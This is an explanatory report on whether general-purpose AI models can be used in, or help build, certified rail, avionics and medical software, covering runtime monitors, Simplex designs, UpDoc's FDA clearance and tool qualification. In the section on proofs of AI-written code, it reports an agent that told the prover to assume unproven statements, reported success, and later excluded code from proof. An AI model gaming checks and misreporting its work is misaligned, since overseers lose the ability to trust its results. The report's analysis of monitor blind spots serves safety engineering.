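
### What a train gains by being able to stop

If a train's detector fails or reports low confidence, the train can usually brake to a halt, and the signalling keeps other trains away from it. Rail engineers can therefore design systems in which many failures of a learned component cause only delays. Monitors that detect problems are much more useful on trains than in aircraft, because an aircraft can't stop in flight, and if its software shuts down, the crew or another system has to keep flying it.

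Stopping helps only if something prompts it. A network that confidently reports a clear track when someone is lying on it gives the train no reason to brake. The detector also has to see far enough ahead. A train travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.8 m/s² takes about 1.2 kilometres to stop. At 40 km/h it takes 77 metres. Human drivers on fast lines often cannot stop in time, which is one reason matching their performance is a modest target.

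False alarms are a problem too. The project's 1% target counts only missed obstacles, so a detector that reported an obstacle in every image would score perfectly, but the train could never run. Even one false alarm in a million images, at ten images a second, would mean an emergency stop about every 28 hours of running. Such stops delay other trains and can injure standing passengers, and EPSF's smoke example shows that a stopped train is not always safe.

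Rail's long experience with automation also weakens the case for AI. Boucault and colleagues note that fully automatic metros have run since the 1980s, starting with lines in Kobe and Lille. These metros exchange information with equipment on the track, so they do not need cameras to read signals. Machine learning is attractive when an operator wants to run driverless trains on existing lines without modifying the infrastructure. A safety authority can reasonably ask why the operator does not install conventional equipment instead, and on a busy line the only reason may be cost. On thousands of kilometres of rural track, though, the cost of that equipment could rule out driverless trains altogether.

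### General-purpose models in rail safety functions

None of these rail documents addresses the use of a general-purpose model to make safety decisions. EPSF covers supervised learning for perception, and CENELEC's draft mentions large language models only for producing code, documents and tests.

The nearest case is a monitor from safe.trAIn called PROWL, which looks for objects outside the detector's operational design domain. PROWL uses a broadly trained vision model to convert parts of an image into lists of numbers. The model helps because its training covered far more than railways. PROWL compares the numbers with stored examples of objects that belong in the domain and flags anything that matches none of them. Zeller reports that it flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box, neither of which was among the objects defined for that test. But PROWL only supplements the other detectors,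 and it sometimes flags a person in an unusual pose as unknown. Zeller and Schnitzer still listed reliable detection of unfamiliar scenes as something the safety argument needed.

A driverless train would also have to deal with its passengers in an emergency, which Foreste and colleagues list among the processes that designers have yet to describe in enough detail. A language model could answer frightened passengers in their own language, but if there is smoke in a tunnel, either telling them to stay aboard or telling them to get out could be fatal. The system could not fall back on stopping the train, because it would already have stopped.

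## Can a general-purpose model work inside a certified system?

A voice assistant for a driverless train would be much easier to approve if it could only choose among ten announcements written in advance by the railway, and if conventional software ruled out the wrong ones whenever there was smoke in the tunnel. The language model would still be useful for working out what a passenger is asking. But the safety argument would depend on the announcements and the software that restricts them, and an assessor can examine both under the ordinary rail standard.

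In a design like this, engineers arrange the rest of the system so that safety does not depend on the model being right. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, call this separating capability from authority. The model proposes actions, and other components control whether they take effect. Engineers can do this in several ways, and most real systems would combine them.

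### Partitioning

An aircraft computer that runs many programs gives each one its own block of memory and its own slots of processor time. The hardware and operating system enforce these limits, and engineers call this partitioning. Suppose the assistant that answers pilots' questions about manuals, at level D, shares a computer with the spoiler software, at level A. If the assistant freezes or tries to write outside its own memory, the spoiler logic still runs every 20 milliseconds.

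Without partitioning, DO-178C would put both programs at level A, because a fault in either could disable the other. The partitioning mechanism has to meet the highest level assigned to any software it separates. The rail and medical standards have similar rules. A large language model needs far more computing power than most avionics computers have, so a designer would probably give it separate hardware with one narrow data link. This makes the separation easier to demonstrate.

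Partitioning protects other programs from the model's crashes, but not from errors in its output. If the spoiler software acted on messages from the assistant, partitioning would not stop a well-formed message with the wrong content. Partitioning is therefore enough by itself only if no safety function uses the model's output.

### A monitor with a simple fallback

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a 9 g turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Onboard software detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the desert. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce runtime monitors, which check a system while it operates and override it when necessary. The software did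 not rely on information about how the pilot made decisions, so it would have worked the same way with a neural network at the controls.

The classic version is the Simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a baseline controller that *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes as certified in advance to keep the system within a safe region, and a switch between them. The monitor applies a rule of this kind:

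$$u = \begin{cases} u_{advanced} & \text{if the baseline could still recover afterwards} \\ u_{baseline} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *u* is the command that reaches the machine.

The monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer avoid it. For a diving aircraft, suppose the fallback takes a time *t* to level the wings and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at a rate *a*. If the aircraft is descending at speed *w*, the monitor must intervene while the height is still at least

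$$h = wt + \frac{w^2}{2a}$$

An aircraft descending at 250 metres per second that takes one second to roll and then accelerates upward at 40 m/s² loses about 1,030 metres before it stops descending, so a monitor that waited until 800 metres to intervene would be too late.

This design has a big advantage for a component that changes often. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor does not get harder as the advanced controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. A vendor could in principle replace its model every few months without reopening the safety argument. However, Hobbs and colleagues add that even with a monitor, some confidence in the advanced controller is still needed.

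Aviation has an industry standard for this approach, ASTM F3269. It was first published in 2017 for drones and has covered aircraft systems more broadly since 2021. The standard lets a developer bound the behaviour of a "complex function" with a monitor and recovery functions that have stronger assurance than the complex function. An applicant can propose this method, but the authority must accept it for the particular aircraft.

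Even the fallback can be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a checker tests each proposed recovery plan before the system relies on it. If the new plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed. In a case study, a system using neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The safety argument depends on the checker and on its description of how aircraft move, which engineers understand very well.

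### A deterministic core: UpDoc

Another option is a deterministic core, in which conventional software makes the safety-relevant decision, so there is no model decision to override. The best public example is UpDoc, a prescription app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. A clinician enters the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose range and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by typing, chatting or speaking, or connects a glucose meter, and the app calculates the next dose.

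The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application (FDA, 2025, K253281). The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. According to the manufacturer's summary, the key differences were voice and chat entry and some extra safety features for symptoms. UpDoc submitted software, cybersecurity and usability testing, but no clinical testing.

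The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* divides UpDoc's cloud software into a Conversation Service (the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service. The software computes doses from the clinician's settings. The FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan that lets UpDoc add insulins or languages without a new application, but every change must maintain "deterministic insulin dosing logic".

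Several limits apply to the dose:

| Situation | What the software does |
| --- | --- |
| The rule calls for a large change | Limits each adjustment to 20%, unless the clinician chose another figure |
| Glucose stays high | Allows an increase only every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides |
| The dose keeps falling | Asks the clinician to review the case |
| The patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover | Locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention |

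Engineers can specify and test all of this like any other calculator.

### Whether the FDA cleared a language model

In June, UpDoc (2026) announced what it described as the first clearance for patient-facing language models, but in September the health department said the FDA had authorised no generative AI device. Neither FDA document mentions a language model, so the two documents do not resolve this conflict. MedTech Dive reported the department's statement and quoted UpDoc's chief executive in the same article, but did not address the conflict.

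The FDA's documents are good evidence that it reviewed a dose calculator with a conversational interface and accepted the testing. They do not show that the FDA assessed a language model, or that the product lacks one. The FDA's public summary of Aidoc's first foundation-model product did not mention the model either. UpDoc's announcement is good evidence of what the company sells, since hospitals would object if it misdescribed its product, but weaker evidence of what the FDA examined. The department's statement shows how it classified authorised devices in September.

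All three could be true if the department counts a device as generative only when the generated text performs the medical function, or if the company added the language model after the clearance or kept it outside what it regards as the device. One of the statements might also be wrong. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) raised the possibility that the announcement concerned a newer clearance, but a week later HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) linked it to K253281. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

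On any of these readings, the clearance does not show that a language model can safely decide insulin doses. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) also reports that the model does not decide whether to change a dose.

### One message from the patient to the dose

A patient might tell the app, "One-fifteen this morning, forty units last night. I was a bit shaky, but I'm fine now." Innolitics used the FDA's documents and the app maker's patents to infer how the app probably handles such a message. The errors and safeguards below are hypothetical, except for the dose limits.

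| Step | Correct result | Possible error | What could stop the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software turns speech into text | 115 | 150 | The app repeats the number and the patient corrects it |
| A language model extracts the facts | Glucose 115, dose 40, shaky | "No symptoms", because the patient feels fine now | The app asks about each symptom separately |
| Conventional code checks the data | Accepts 115 | Accepts 150, which is just as plausible | Nothing at this step |
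| The Clinical Service applies the plan | Responds to the symptom | Calculates correctly from wrong facts | The 20% limit and the maximum dose |
| The app gives the instruction | The service's exact words | A model rewords them and changes the meaning | The app displays fixed wording |

Suppose the plan averages three morning readings, in milligrams per decilitre, and raises the dose by 10% if the average is above 130. The patient's true readings are 115, 125 and 120, so the average is 120 and the dose should not rise. If the app hears 150 instead of 115, the average becomes

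$$\frac{150 + 125 + 120}{3} \approx 132$$

and the dose goes up from 40 units to 44. The core has followed its rule perfectly. Zheng and colleagues warn about this kind of error, which satisfies the format of an interface and still invalidates the reasoning that follows.

Four extra units may do little harm, but speech software that mishears a patient's accent once may do so every week. The 20% limit applies to each increase, not to the total, so four increases of 20% would take the dose from 40 units to 83. At the shortest interval, the fourth would come nine days after the first. The patient's true readings would fall as the dose rose, so this would happen only if the app kept mishearing them. The clinician's maximum dose might then be the only limit left.

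The lost symptom is arguably worse than the misheard number, because shakiness is a common sign of low blood sugar and the lock cannot work if that symptom never reaches the Clinical Service. Innolitics concludes that the main risk from the language model is now a failure to extract and pass on the right facts, rather than an invented dose.

Designers can reduce that risk by using the model for fewer steps. For example, a connected meter sends its reading without any speech, and a patient can report shakiness by pressing a button.

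Neither of the FDA's public documents gives an error rate for the Conversation Service. The usability studies found that people could operate the app without making mistakes that endangered them, which is relevant but isn't an error rate. The change control plan classes new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, as improvements to the interface. That makes sense for an app with a keypad, but if patients can speak to the app in a new language, it could also mishear numbers in that language. The plan does require testing and, depending on the risk, a further study with users.

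Some clinical evidence supports the general idea. A 2023 paper in JAMA Network Open found that the technology helped patients reach the right dose sooner and control their glucose better, according to Digital Health Insights. But Innolitics reports that the trial ended in December 2022, before the release of GPT-4, one of the models UpDoc was reportedly using by 2024.

### Multiplying two small probabilities

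In some products, a calculator cannot make the important decision because the model's text is the product. Their designers may add a monitor that checks each output and blocks the dangerous ones. Suppose the model errs dangerously once in 1,000 outputs and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the monitor's failures are independent of the model's, multiplying the two figures gives one dangerous output in a million, but without that independence the calculation is not valid.

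The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{harmful output}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{error})$$

where the last term is the chance that the monitor misses the errors this particular model makes in use. The monitor's score on other errors can stand in for it only if the monitor's misses are independent of the model's errors. Often they are not. An ambiguous question, for example, can confuse both.

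Suppose the monitor always misses a share *c* of the model's errors, because both systems have the same blind spot, and misses one in 1,000 of the rest:

$$P(\text{harmful output}) = 0.001 \times \left[c + (1-c) \times 0.001\right]$$

| Share of errors in the common blind spot | Dangerous outputs that get through |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

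A blind spot that covers only 1% of the errors makes the system eleven times worse than the simple multiplication suggests.

Measuring the blind spot takes as many outputs as testing the one-in-a-million claim directly. By the formula for failure-free trials, the company needs about 3,000 genuine errors, with no misses, to show that the monitor misses at most one in 1,000. The model makes one such error per 1,000 outputs, so collecting them takes about three million outputs. The company could write 3,000 false answers with much less work, but they might not include the kind that the model produces and the monitor misses.

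A simple monitor avoids this problem when it can calculate exactly whether an output breaks a rule. For example, code that compares each dose with the clinician's maximum will reject every dose above it, however often the model proposes one, provided that the code works and has the right maximum. Engineers can verify that code by conventional methods, but they cannot do the same for a monitor with a rule such as "reject bad advice".

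### What a monitor can recognise

A monitor needs its own specification of "unsafe", so developers still face part of the problem of specifying the model. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. A program can check that distance, which is much easier than flying in formation.

Few rules about language are easy for a program to check. Checking the cockpit aid's radio frequencies against the published list catches any that the model invents. But if the pilot asks for the control tower and the model suggests the ground controller's frequency, the check passes because that frequency is on the list. To catch this error, the checking program would have to interpret the pilot's request, which is the task the language model was meant to do.

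The monitor also can't detect some dangers by the time it has to act. Zheng and colleagues note that some properties take too long to compute, and that others depend on hidden physical states or future events. For example, whether a dose of fast-acting insulin before dinner is safe depends partly on whether the patient then eats.

One response is to make the monitor more capable. The US health research agency ARPA-H is funding a supervisory AI that will monitor clinical AI agents after deployment for unsafe recommendations and unfamiliar situations. A Stanford University team plans to filter out unusual cases, then apply rules, then use an auditing agent that researches individual claims and gives its reasons. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that Warraich, who spoke for the programme, expected the supervisor to be harder to build than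 the clinical agent it monitors.

The supervisor could catch errors that no simple rule describes. But if it is also a language model, its developers again have to estimate how often it makes the same mistakes as the clinical agent. They would also have to validate a second complex system, whereas Simplex uses a simple monitor.

### Tasks without a safe fallback

Even a perfect monitor is useful only if the system has a safe action to fall back on. Airliners cannot stop as trains can, but Hobbs and colleagues describe fixed-wing aircraft that circle in a safe area. An aircraft can do this only until its fuel runs low.

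UpDoc's fallback is to lock and send the patient to a doctor. For someone with type 2 diabetes whose dose was fine yesterday, a short delay is often tolerable. The fallback works less well at night if the patient feels ill and cannot reach a doctor.

Conversation can be even harder. If a patient tells a therapy chatbot about plans for suicide and the monitor blocks the reply, silence may be dangerous. A fixed message with an emergency number is better, and a counsellor who can take over within seconds is better still. But somebody has to employ counsellors day and night, and the company may have built the chatbot because there were too few of them. If the monitor intervened in 1% of 10,000 daily conversations, people would have to take over 100 times a day.

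### People as the final check

Many designs leave the final decision to a person. This can work very well when errors are quickly noticed. If a pilot accepts a wrong radio frequency, for example, either nobody answers or the wrong controller does, and the pilot finds out within seconds. It works less well when the machine is usually right and errors are hard to see, because people tend to approve what it suggests, which psychologists call automation bias.

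Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in an experiment published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were about 82% and 46%. All the readers were trained specialists looking at the mammograms themselves, although the experiment deliberately included far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make.

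If a checker lets through 80% of a model's errors, a rate of one dangerous output in 1,000 improves only to one in 1,250. Rare errors may be even harder to catch. A pharmacist who reviews 200 replies a day from such a model will receive about one dangerous reply per working week.

A monitor that alerts the pharmacist may raise so many false alarms that the pharmacist learns to dismiss its alerts. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, ten of every eleven alerts will be false.

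Human confirmation also affects who is blamed. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how these devices perform, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Doctors have an interest in this outcome, but the argument is sound because a company can study millions of replies, while a doctor sees them one at a time.

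Better design can strengthen the human check. A radiologist can record an opinion before seeing the software's suggestion. A hospital can plant known errors and measure how many its staff catch, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The person checking also needs something independent to compare with the model's output. A diabetic patient whose meter reads 115 can see that "150" on the screen is wrong, but a patient confirming a summary of last night's symptoms can compare it only with memory.

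## Can general-purpose models help to build certified software?

A language model can also help to build certified software without being part of it. The model can draft requirements, code, tests or proofs. Engineers then check these drafts in the usual way and install only conventional software, so the authority examines a program with a specification and traceable lines of code.

Under DO-178C, which does not license individual programmers, a novice may write level A code as long as others check it properly. A model's draft can go through the same checks, but difficulties start when the model also does some of the checking.

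### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification provides evidence that developers can trust a tool's output without checking it. Avionics companies don't usually qualify their compilers, for example, because they test the executable programs that the compilers produce.

In September 2026 EASA stated the same principle for AI: "Tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If a safety-related activity relies on output without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, under DO-178C a qualified tool should give at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

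A companion standard, DO-330, contains the detailed objectives. The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the software's assurance level and on three criteria. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains these criteria. The levels below are from EASA's guidance on avionics software.

| Criterion | Example | Software level A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
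| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error | Code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and developers use its result to skip other work too | Proof tool that replaces some tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, but replaces only the check it performs | Coding-rule checker | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

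TQL-1 is the strictest, and Rapita Systems compares its rigour to that of level A software. At TQL-5, users specify and test only the functions they need. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the tool's requirements must describe everything the tool does.

Rail standards sort software tools into three classes. AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128* describes them for the previous standard, and EN 50716 keeps them, according to QA Systems' *From EN 50128 to EN 50716*. T1 tools affect neither the checks nor the final program. A fault in a T2 tool could make the result of a check wrong, and a fault in a T3 tool could put an error into the program. A language model that writes tests would be T2, and one that writes code would be T3. For a T3 tool, the supplier needs evidence either that the output conforms to its specification or that other measures detect the failures. Ordinary checking can provide the second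 kind of evidence. CENELEC's draft amendment adds advice on validating AI output, keeping roles independent and recording the version of a cloud-based model.

For medical devices, the quality standard ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in development and production, with effort in proportion to the risk. Medical-device rules don't set graded levels for this validation.

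### A model drafts a function and its tests

Consider again the spoiler software, whose weight-on-wheels switch bounces at touchdown. Suppose the low-level requirement, at level A, is: "Every 20 milliseconds, read the switch. Set ON_GROUND to true if the last ten readings were all closed, and otherwise to false." A model drafts this code:

```
if Closed then
   Count := Count + 1;
elsif Count > 0 then
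   Count := Count - 1;
end if;
On_Ground := Count >= 10;
```

The code has two faults. An open reading should reset the count to zero, but the code lowers it by one, as many everyday routines for noisy switches do. The count also has no upper limit, so if the program stores it in eight bits, it overflows after about five seconds on the ground.

In the same session, the model writes a test with one open reading, then nine closed, one open and two closed. The count reaches ten, the test expects ON_GROUND to be true, and the code passes. The test also makes every decision both true and false, which achieves full MC/DC because each decision has a single condition. But under the requirement ON_GROUND should be false, because only two closed readings follow the last open one.

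| Level A objective | Evidence | If the same model wrote the code and the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code follows the coding standard | Report from a conventional checker | Still valid |
| The code complies with its low-level requirements | Comparison by an independent reviewer | Still valid, and a careful reviewer would notice the missing reset |
| The code is accurate and consistent | Review, or proof that no overflow can occur | Still valid, and a proof tool would find the overflow |
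| The executable program complies with its low-level requirements | Tests whose expected results come from the requirements | Fails, because the test repeats the code's mistake |
| The tests achieve MC/DC | Report from a coverage tool | The tool reports 100% but the coverage comes from a wrong test |

DO-178C already guards against this for human developers. Where an objective requires independence, the person who wrote the code should not also write the tests of its low-level requirements. The rule does not settle whether a second session of the same model counts as a different author.

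An engineer could repair the evidence by writing the expected results from the requirement, or by checking each one against it. The engineer could also write the requirement as a formal contract, stating that ON_GROUND is true exactly when the last ten readings were closed. A proof tool would then find both faults, whoever wrote the code. The company would not have to qualify the language model. If the proof replaced tests, the company would have to qualify the proof tool at TQL-4, but that tool is a conventional program with a definite specification.

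### Does a fresh session help?

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often models repeat their own mistakes. They had five models write Python programs, kept faulty programs whose errors were fairly hard to find, and asked the models to write tests. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected 14%. In both cases, the tests ran more than 95% of the lines on average. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

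Other studies have found similar problems. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage was a good indicator of a test suite's effectiveness when the model had seen correct code, but not when it had seen buggy code. An avionics developer cannot know in advance whether the code is buggy.

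Konstantinou and colleagues used mostly small models. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, used a newer one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to build three small software services five times each. All 15 programs were correct. The experimenters then measured how many of 46 deliberately planted faults each set of tests could detect:

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
| --- | --- |
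| The session that wrote the code | 85.1% |
| A fresh session of the same model | 95.4% |
| A model from another company, GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |

A fresh session helped and changing the supplier did not, but one pair of models is too few to show whether that is generally true. The experiment also provides little evidence about shared misunderstandings, because the builder had none. Its tests were incomplete but not wrong. However, the fresh session's tests would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, even after a correction for a fault in the experimenters' own test software.

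A large number of tests is not enough for certification. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes software with 937 unit tests and 116 integration tests, plus an automated review by a process that had not written the code. The software still lacks what a certification programme would add, including tests traced to requirements at each level, structural coverage and independent verification.

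### Proofs of AI-written code

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the most ambitious of these projects. AI agents wrote nearly all of a 78,000-line collection of security software in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for proof. The proof tool confirmed 49,280 statements about the code. For one encryption scheme, Philipp spent about six hours supervising work comparable to what had taken a junior developer six weeks. Most of the proofs, however, establish only that the program cannot fail through errors such as overflows or reads outside its memory. Only a few components have been proved to compute the right answer.

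One agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof still succeeded, because nobody had specified the order of the fields as something to prove. The connection opened normally, but the first encrypted packet failed when the software communicated with OpenSSH, an independent program.

In another failure, an agent that could not prove certain statements told the proof tool to assume them, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent later excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. A certification applicant would therefore need to review every assumption and exclusion, not just the final report of success.

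In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried a method for programmers who do not use specialised proof languages. An AI model writes Java, and conventional software translates it into formal models for three verification tools, then returns any failures to the AI model as corrections. For three robot controllers of roughly 220 to 620 lines, all 15 runs ended with verified code, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did. The proofs apply to the translated formal models, so an applicant relying on them would also need confidence in the translator.

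### Reviewers' time and wrong requirements

One person would need 520 hours, or 13 working weeks, to read Philipp's collection at 150 lines an hour, a reasonable pace for careful inspection. Reviewers tire long before that, and they may find generated code harder to question because it looks tidy. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, found that generated C code broke fewer of a car-parts supplier's automated rules than its engineers' production code did. They attributed this to what the rules rewarded, not to better code.

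In a two-week pilot at the same supplier, nine developers could use an assistant to generate, edit or check code. They reported using it most often to check code, including code they had written themselves. That is encouraging, but the checks were simple pattern searches, which cannot show whether a function meets its requirement.

Writing code is only part of the cost of level A software, and much of the rest is verification. A company that uses a model only to write code faster may save less than it hoped, so it will be tempted to have the model do the reviews too.

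A wrong requirement is worse than wrong code, because every later check is made against it. Suppose a model drafts the switch requirement with a hundred readings instead of ten. The sentence is unambiguous, verifiable and detailed, which are among the criteria that *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* lists for DO-178C requirements. The code can match it, the tests can pass and a proof can succeed, so only someone who understands the landing would catch the error. The spoilers would rise 1.8 seconds late, and an airliner landing at 70 metres a second would cover another 126 metres of runway in that time.

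Models can also help to find such problems. In Sion and April's experiment, sessions that worked from the specification before seeing any code raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. None asked whether administrators should be able to read everyone's documents, which the specification did not settle. A model used this way in addition to the normal review needs no qualification, because a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of an engineer's time and nobody treats the absence of an alarm as evidence.

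The same distinction applies to tracing, which *TraceLLM* (2026) describes as laborious and error-prone. Mariotti, Sarti and colleagues, at the train maker Alstom, use a language model to judge whether railway signalling tests cover their requirements, so that engineers can find mismatches early. The model is only an aid if engineers still check every link between tests and requirements. But if they check only the links it flags, the safety evidence depends on its judgement of the rest, and the supplier has to justify it as a T2 tool.

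### Qualifying the model itself

A company that wanted to install level A code written by a model without checking the code would need to qualify the model at TQL-1. It would have to write requirements for everything the model does, including how it behaves when something goes wrong, and then trace and test the model's own implementation. The model could not meet these demands as aircraft software, and using it as a development tool instead would not avoid them.

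TQL-5 is more plausible, because the company would specify only the function it uses and would not need the developer's records. The company would still have to show that a model used to review code finds the errors it is supposed to find. As with a runtime monitor, showing that the model misses at most one error in 1,000 would take about 3,000 representative faulty functions. If the model reviews requirements, the company would also need agreement on which requirements are faulty.

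The company would have to repeat this work after every model update unless it froze one version. QA Systems has each version of its conventional testing tool independently assessed, which is manageable for a product with defined behaviour and occasional releases.

When a task has exact rules, it is better to have the model write a conventional tool and then qualify that tool. *Streamlined Airborne Software Development for Large UAVs* (2025) describes a code generator, not based on a language model, that fills in fixed templates for messages between aircraft systems. Its developers plan to trace each section of generated code back to the interface definition and compare the resulting messages bit by bit. They aim to qualify the toolchain at TQL-5 for software up to level C. A language model could help write a generator like this without the company ever needing to trust the model.

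Standards bodies are starting to address the harder cases. Slides from a June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, list a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) of NVIDIA present an AI reviewer for software requirements and classify it under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. Classification establishes how much confidence in a tool is required, but the company must still supply the evidence to support that confidence.

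## Could an examination of competence replace a specification?

Doctors and pilots do safety-critical work that nobody can specify in full. Authorities examine candidates on a sample of cases and make them practise under supervision before they work alone, rather than tracing their decisions to requirements. In August 2026 the FDA asked whether it could assess medical devices built on generative AI in a similar way.

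In its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks the public 26 questions. Its starting point is that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, because the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

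The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA says the paper proposes no policy change, sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Formal policy could take years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions and accepted its first predetermined change control plans about two years before Congress wrote them into law.

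### What the FDA would examine

The FDA would examine the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, rather than the foundation model inside it. A device's performance also depends on its instructions, the documents it can search, its safeguards and its screen layout, so the law firm WSGR expects that a good score for the model alone would rarely be enough. The comparison with a medical licence is therefore loose, because a model that passed inside one product would have to pass again inside another, while a doctor keeps the same licence when changing hospitals.

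The amount of evidence the FDA wants would depend on where the software falls on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, and advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department ranks high. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

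Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. Software for patients may rank as higher risk than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end by telling someone what to do. Sending everybody to hospital would count as a failure.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. But independence is an imperfect substitute for probability. A supervised tool that is often wrong can do more damage than an autonomous one that is rarely wrong, particularly if the supervisor has stopped reading its output carefully.

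Companies also want to know where the category boundaries are. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for objective criteria and worked examples, but warns that sharp boundaries would lead manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the risks. Covington notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the existing device classes.

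### Ten things to test

The examination would start with benchmarking, which means running the finished device on many standard test cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's job and risk. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the medicines assistant, the imaginary product that answers patients' questions about their drugs.

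| Element | Possible test for a medicines assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising emergencies | A patient asking about a rash cream mentions a swollen tongue in the fifth message |
| Staying within scope | A user tries to talk the assistant into discussing lethal doses |
| Expressing uncertainty | Experts disagree about whether two drugs are safe together |
| Clinical knowledge | A patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen |
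| Gathering information | The right answer depends on whether the patient is pregnant |
| Calculation | A parent gives a child's weight in pounds |
| Communication | The patient misunderstands "twice daily" |
| Robustness | The same question arrives in ten different wordings |
| Performance across groups | The same question arrives in several dialects |
| Acting safely as an agent | The assistant has to stop for approval before ordering a prescription |

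The last element applies only to devices that plan and carry out tasks of several steps.

Testers would set their methods and pass marks in advance. The people marking the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA would expect the same independence if another language model did the marking.

This list covers much more than medical knowledge, and several elements address weaknesses that exam questions would miss. Testing whether the assistant stays within its scope, for instance, can reveal unintended functions, but only those a tester thought to try.

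### Clinical confirmation

After benchmarking, the FDA would want evidence from real or realistic use. It describes five forms, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Run the device on records of real patients, with some synthetic cases where records are scarce.
2. Run it in a working clinic but hide its output from everyone giving care ("shadow deployment").
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
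5. Follow real patients in a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

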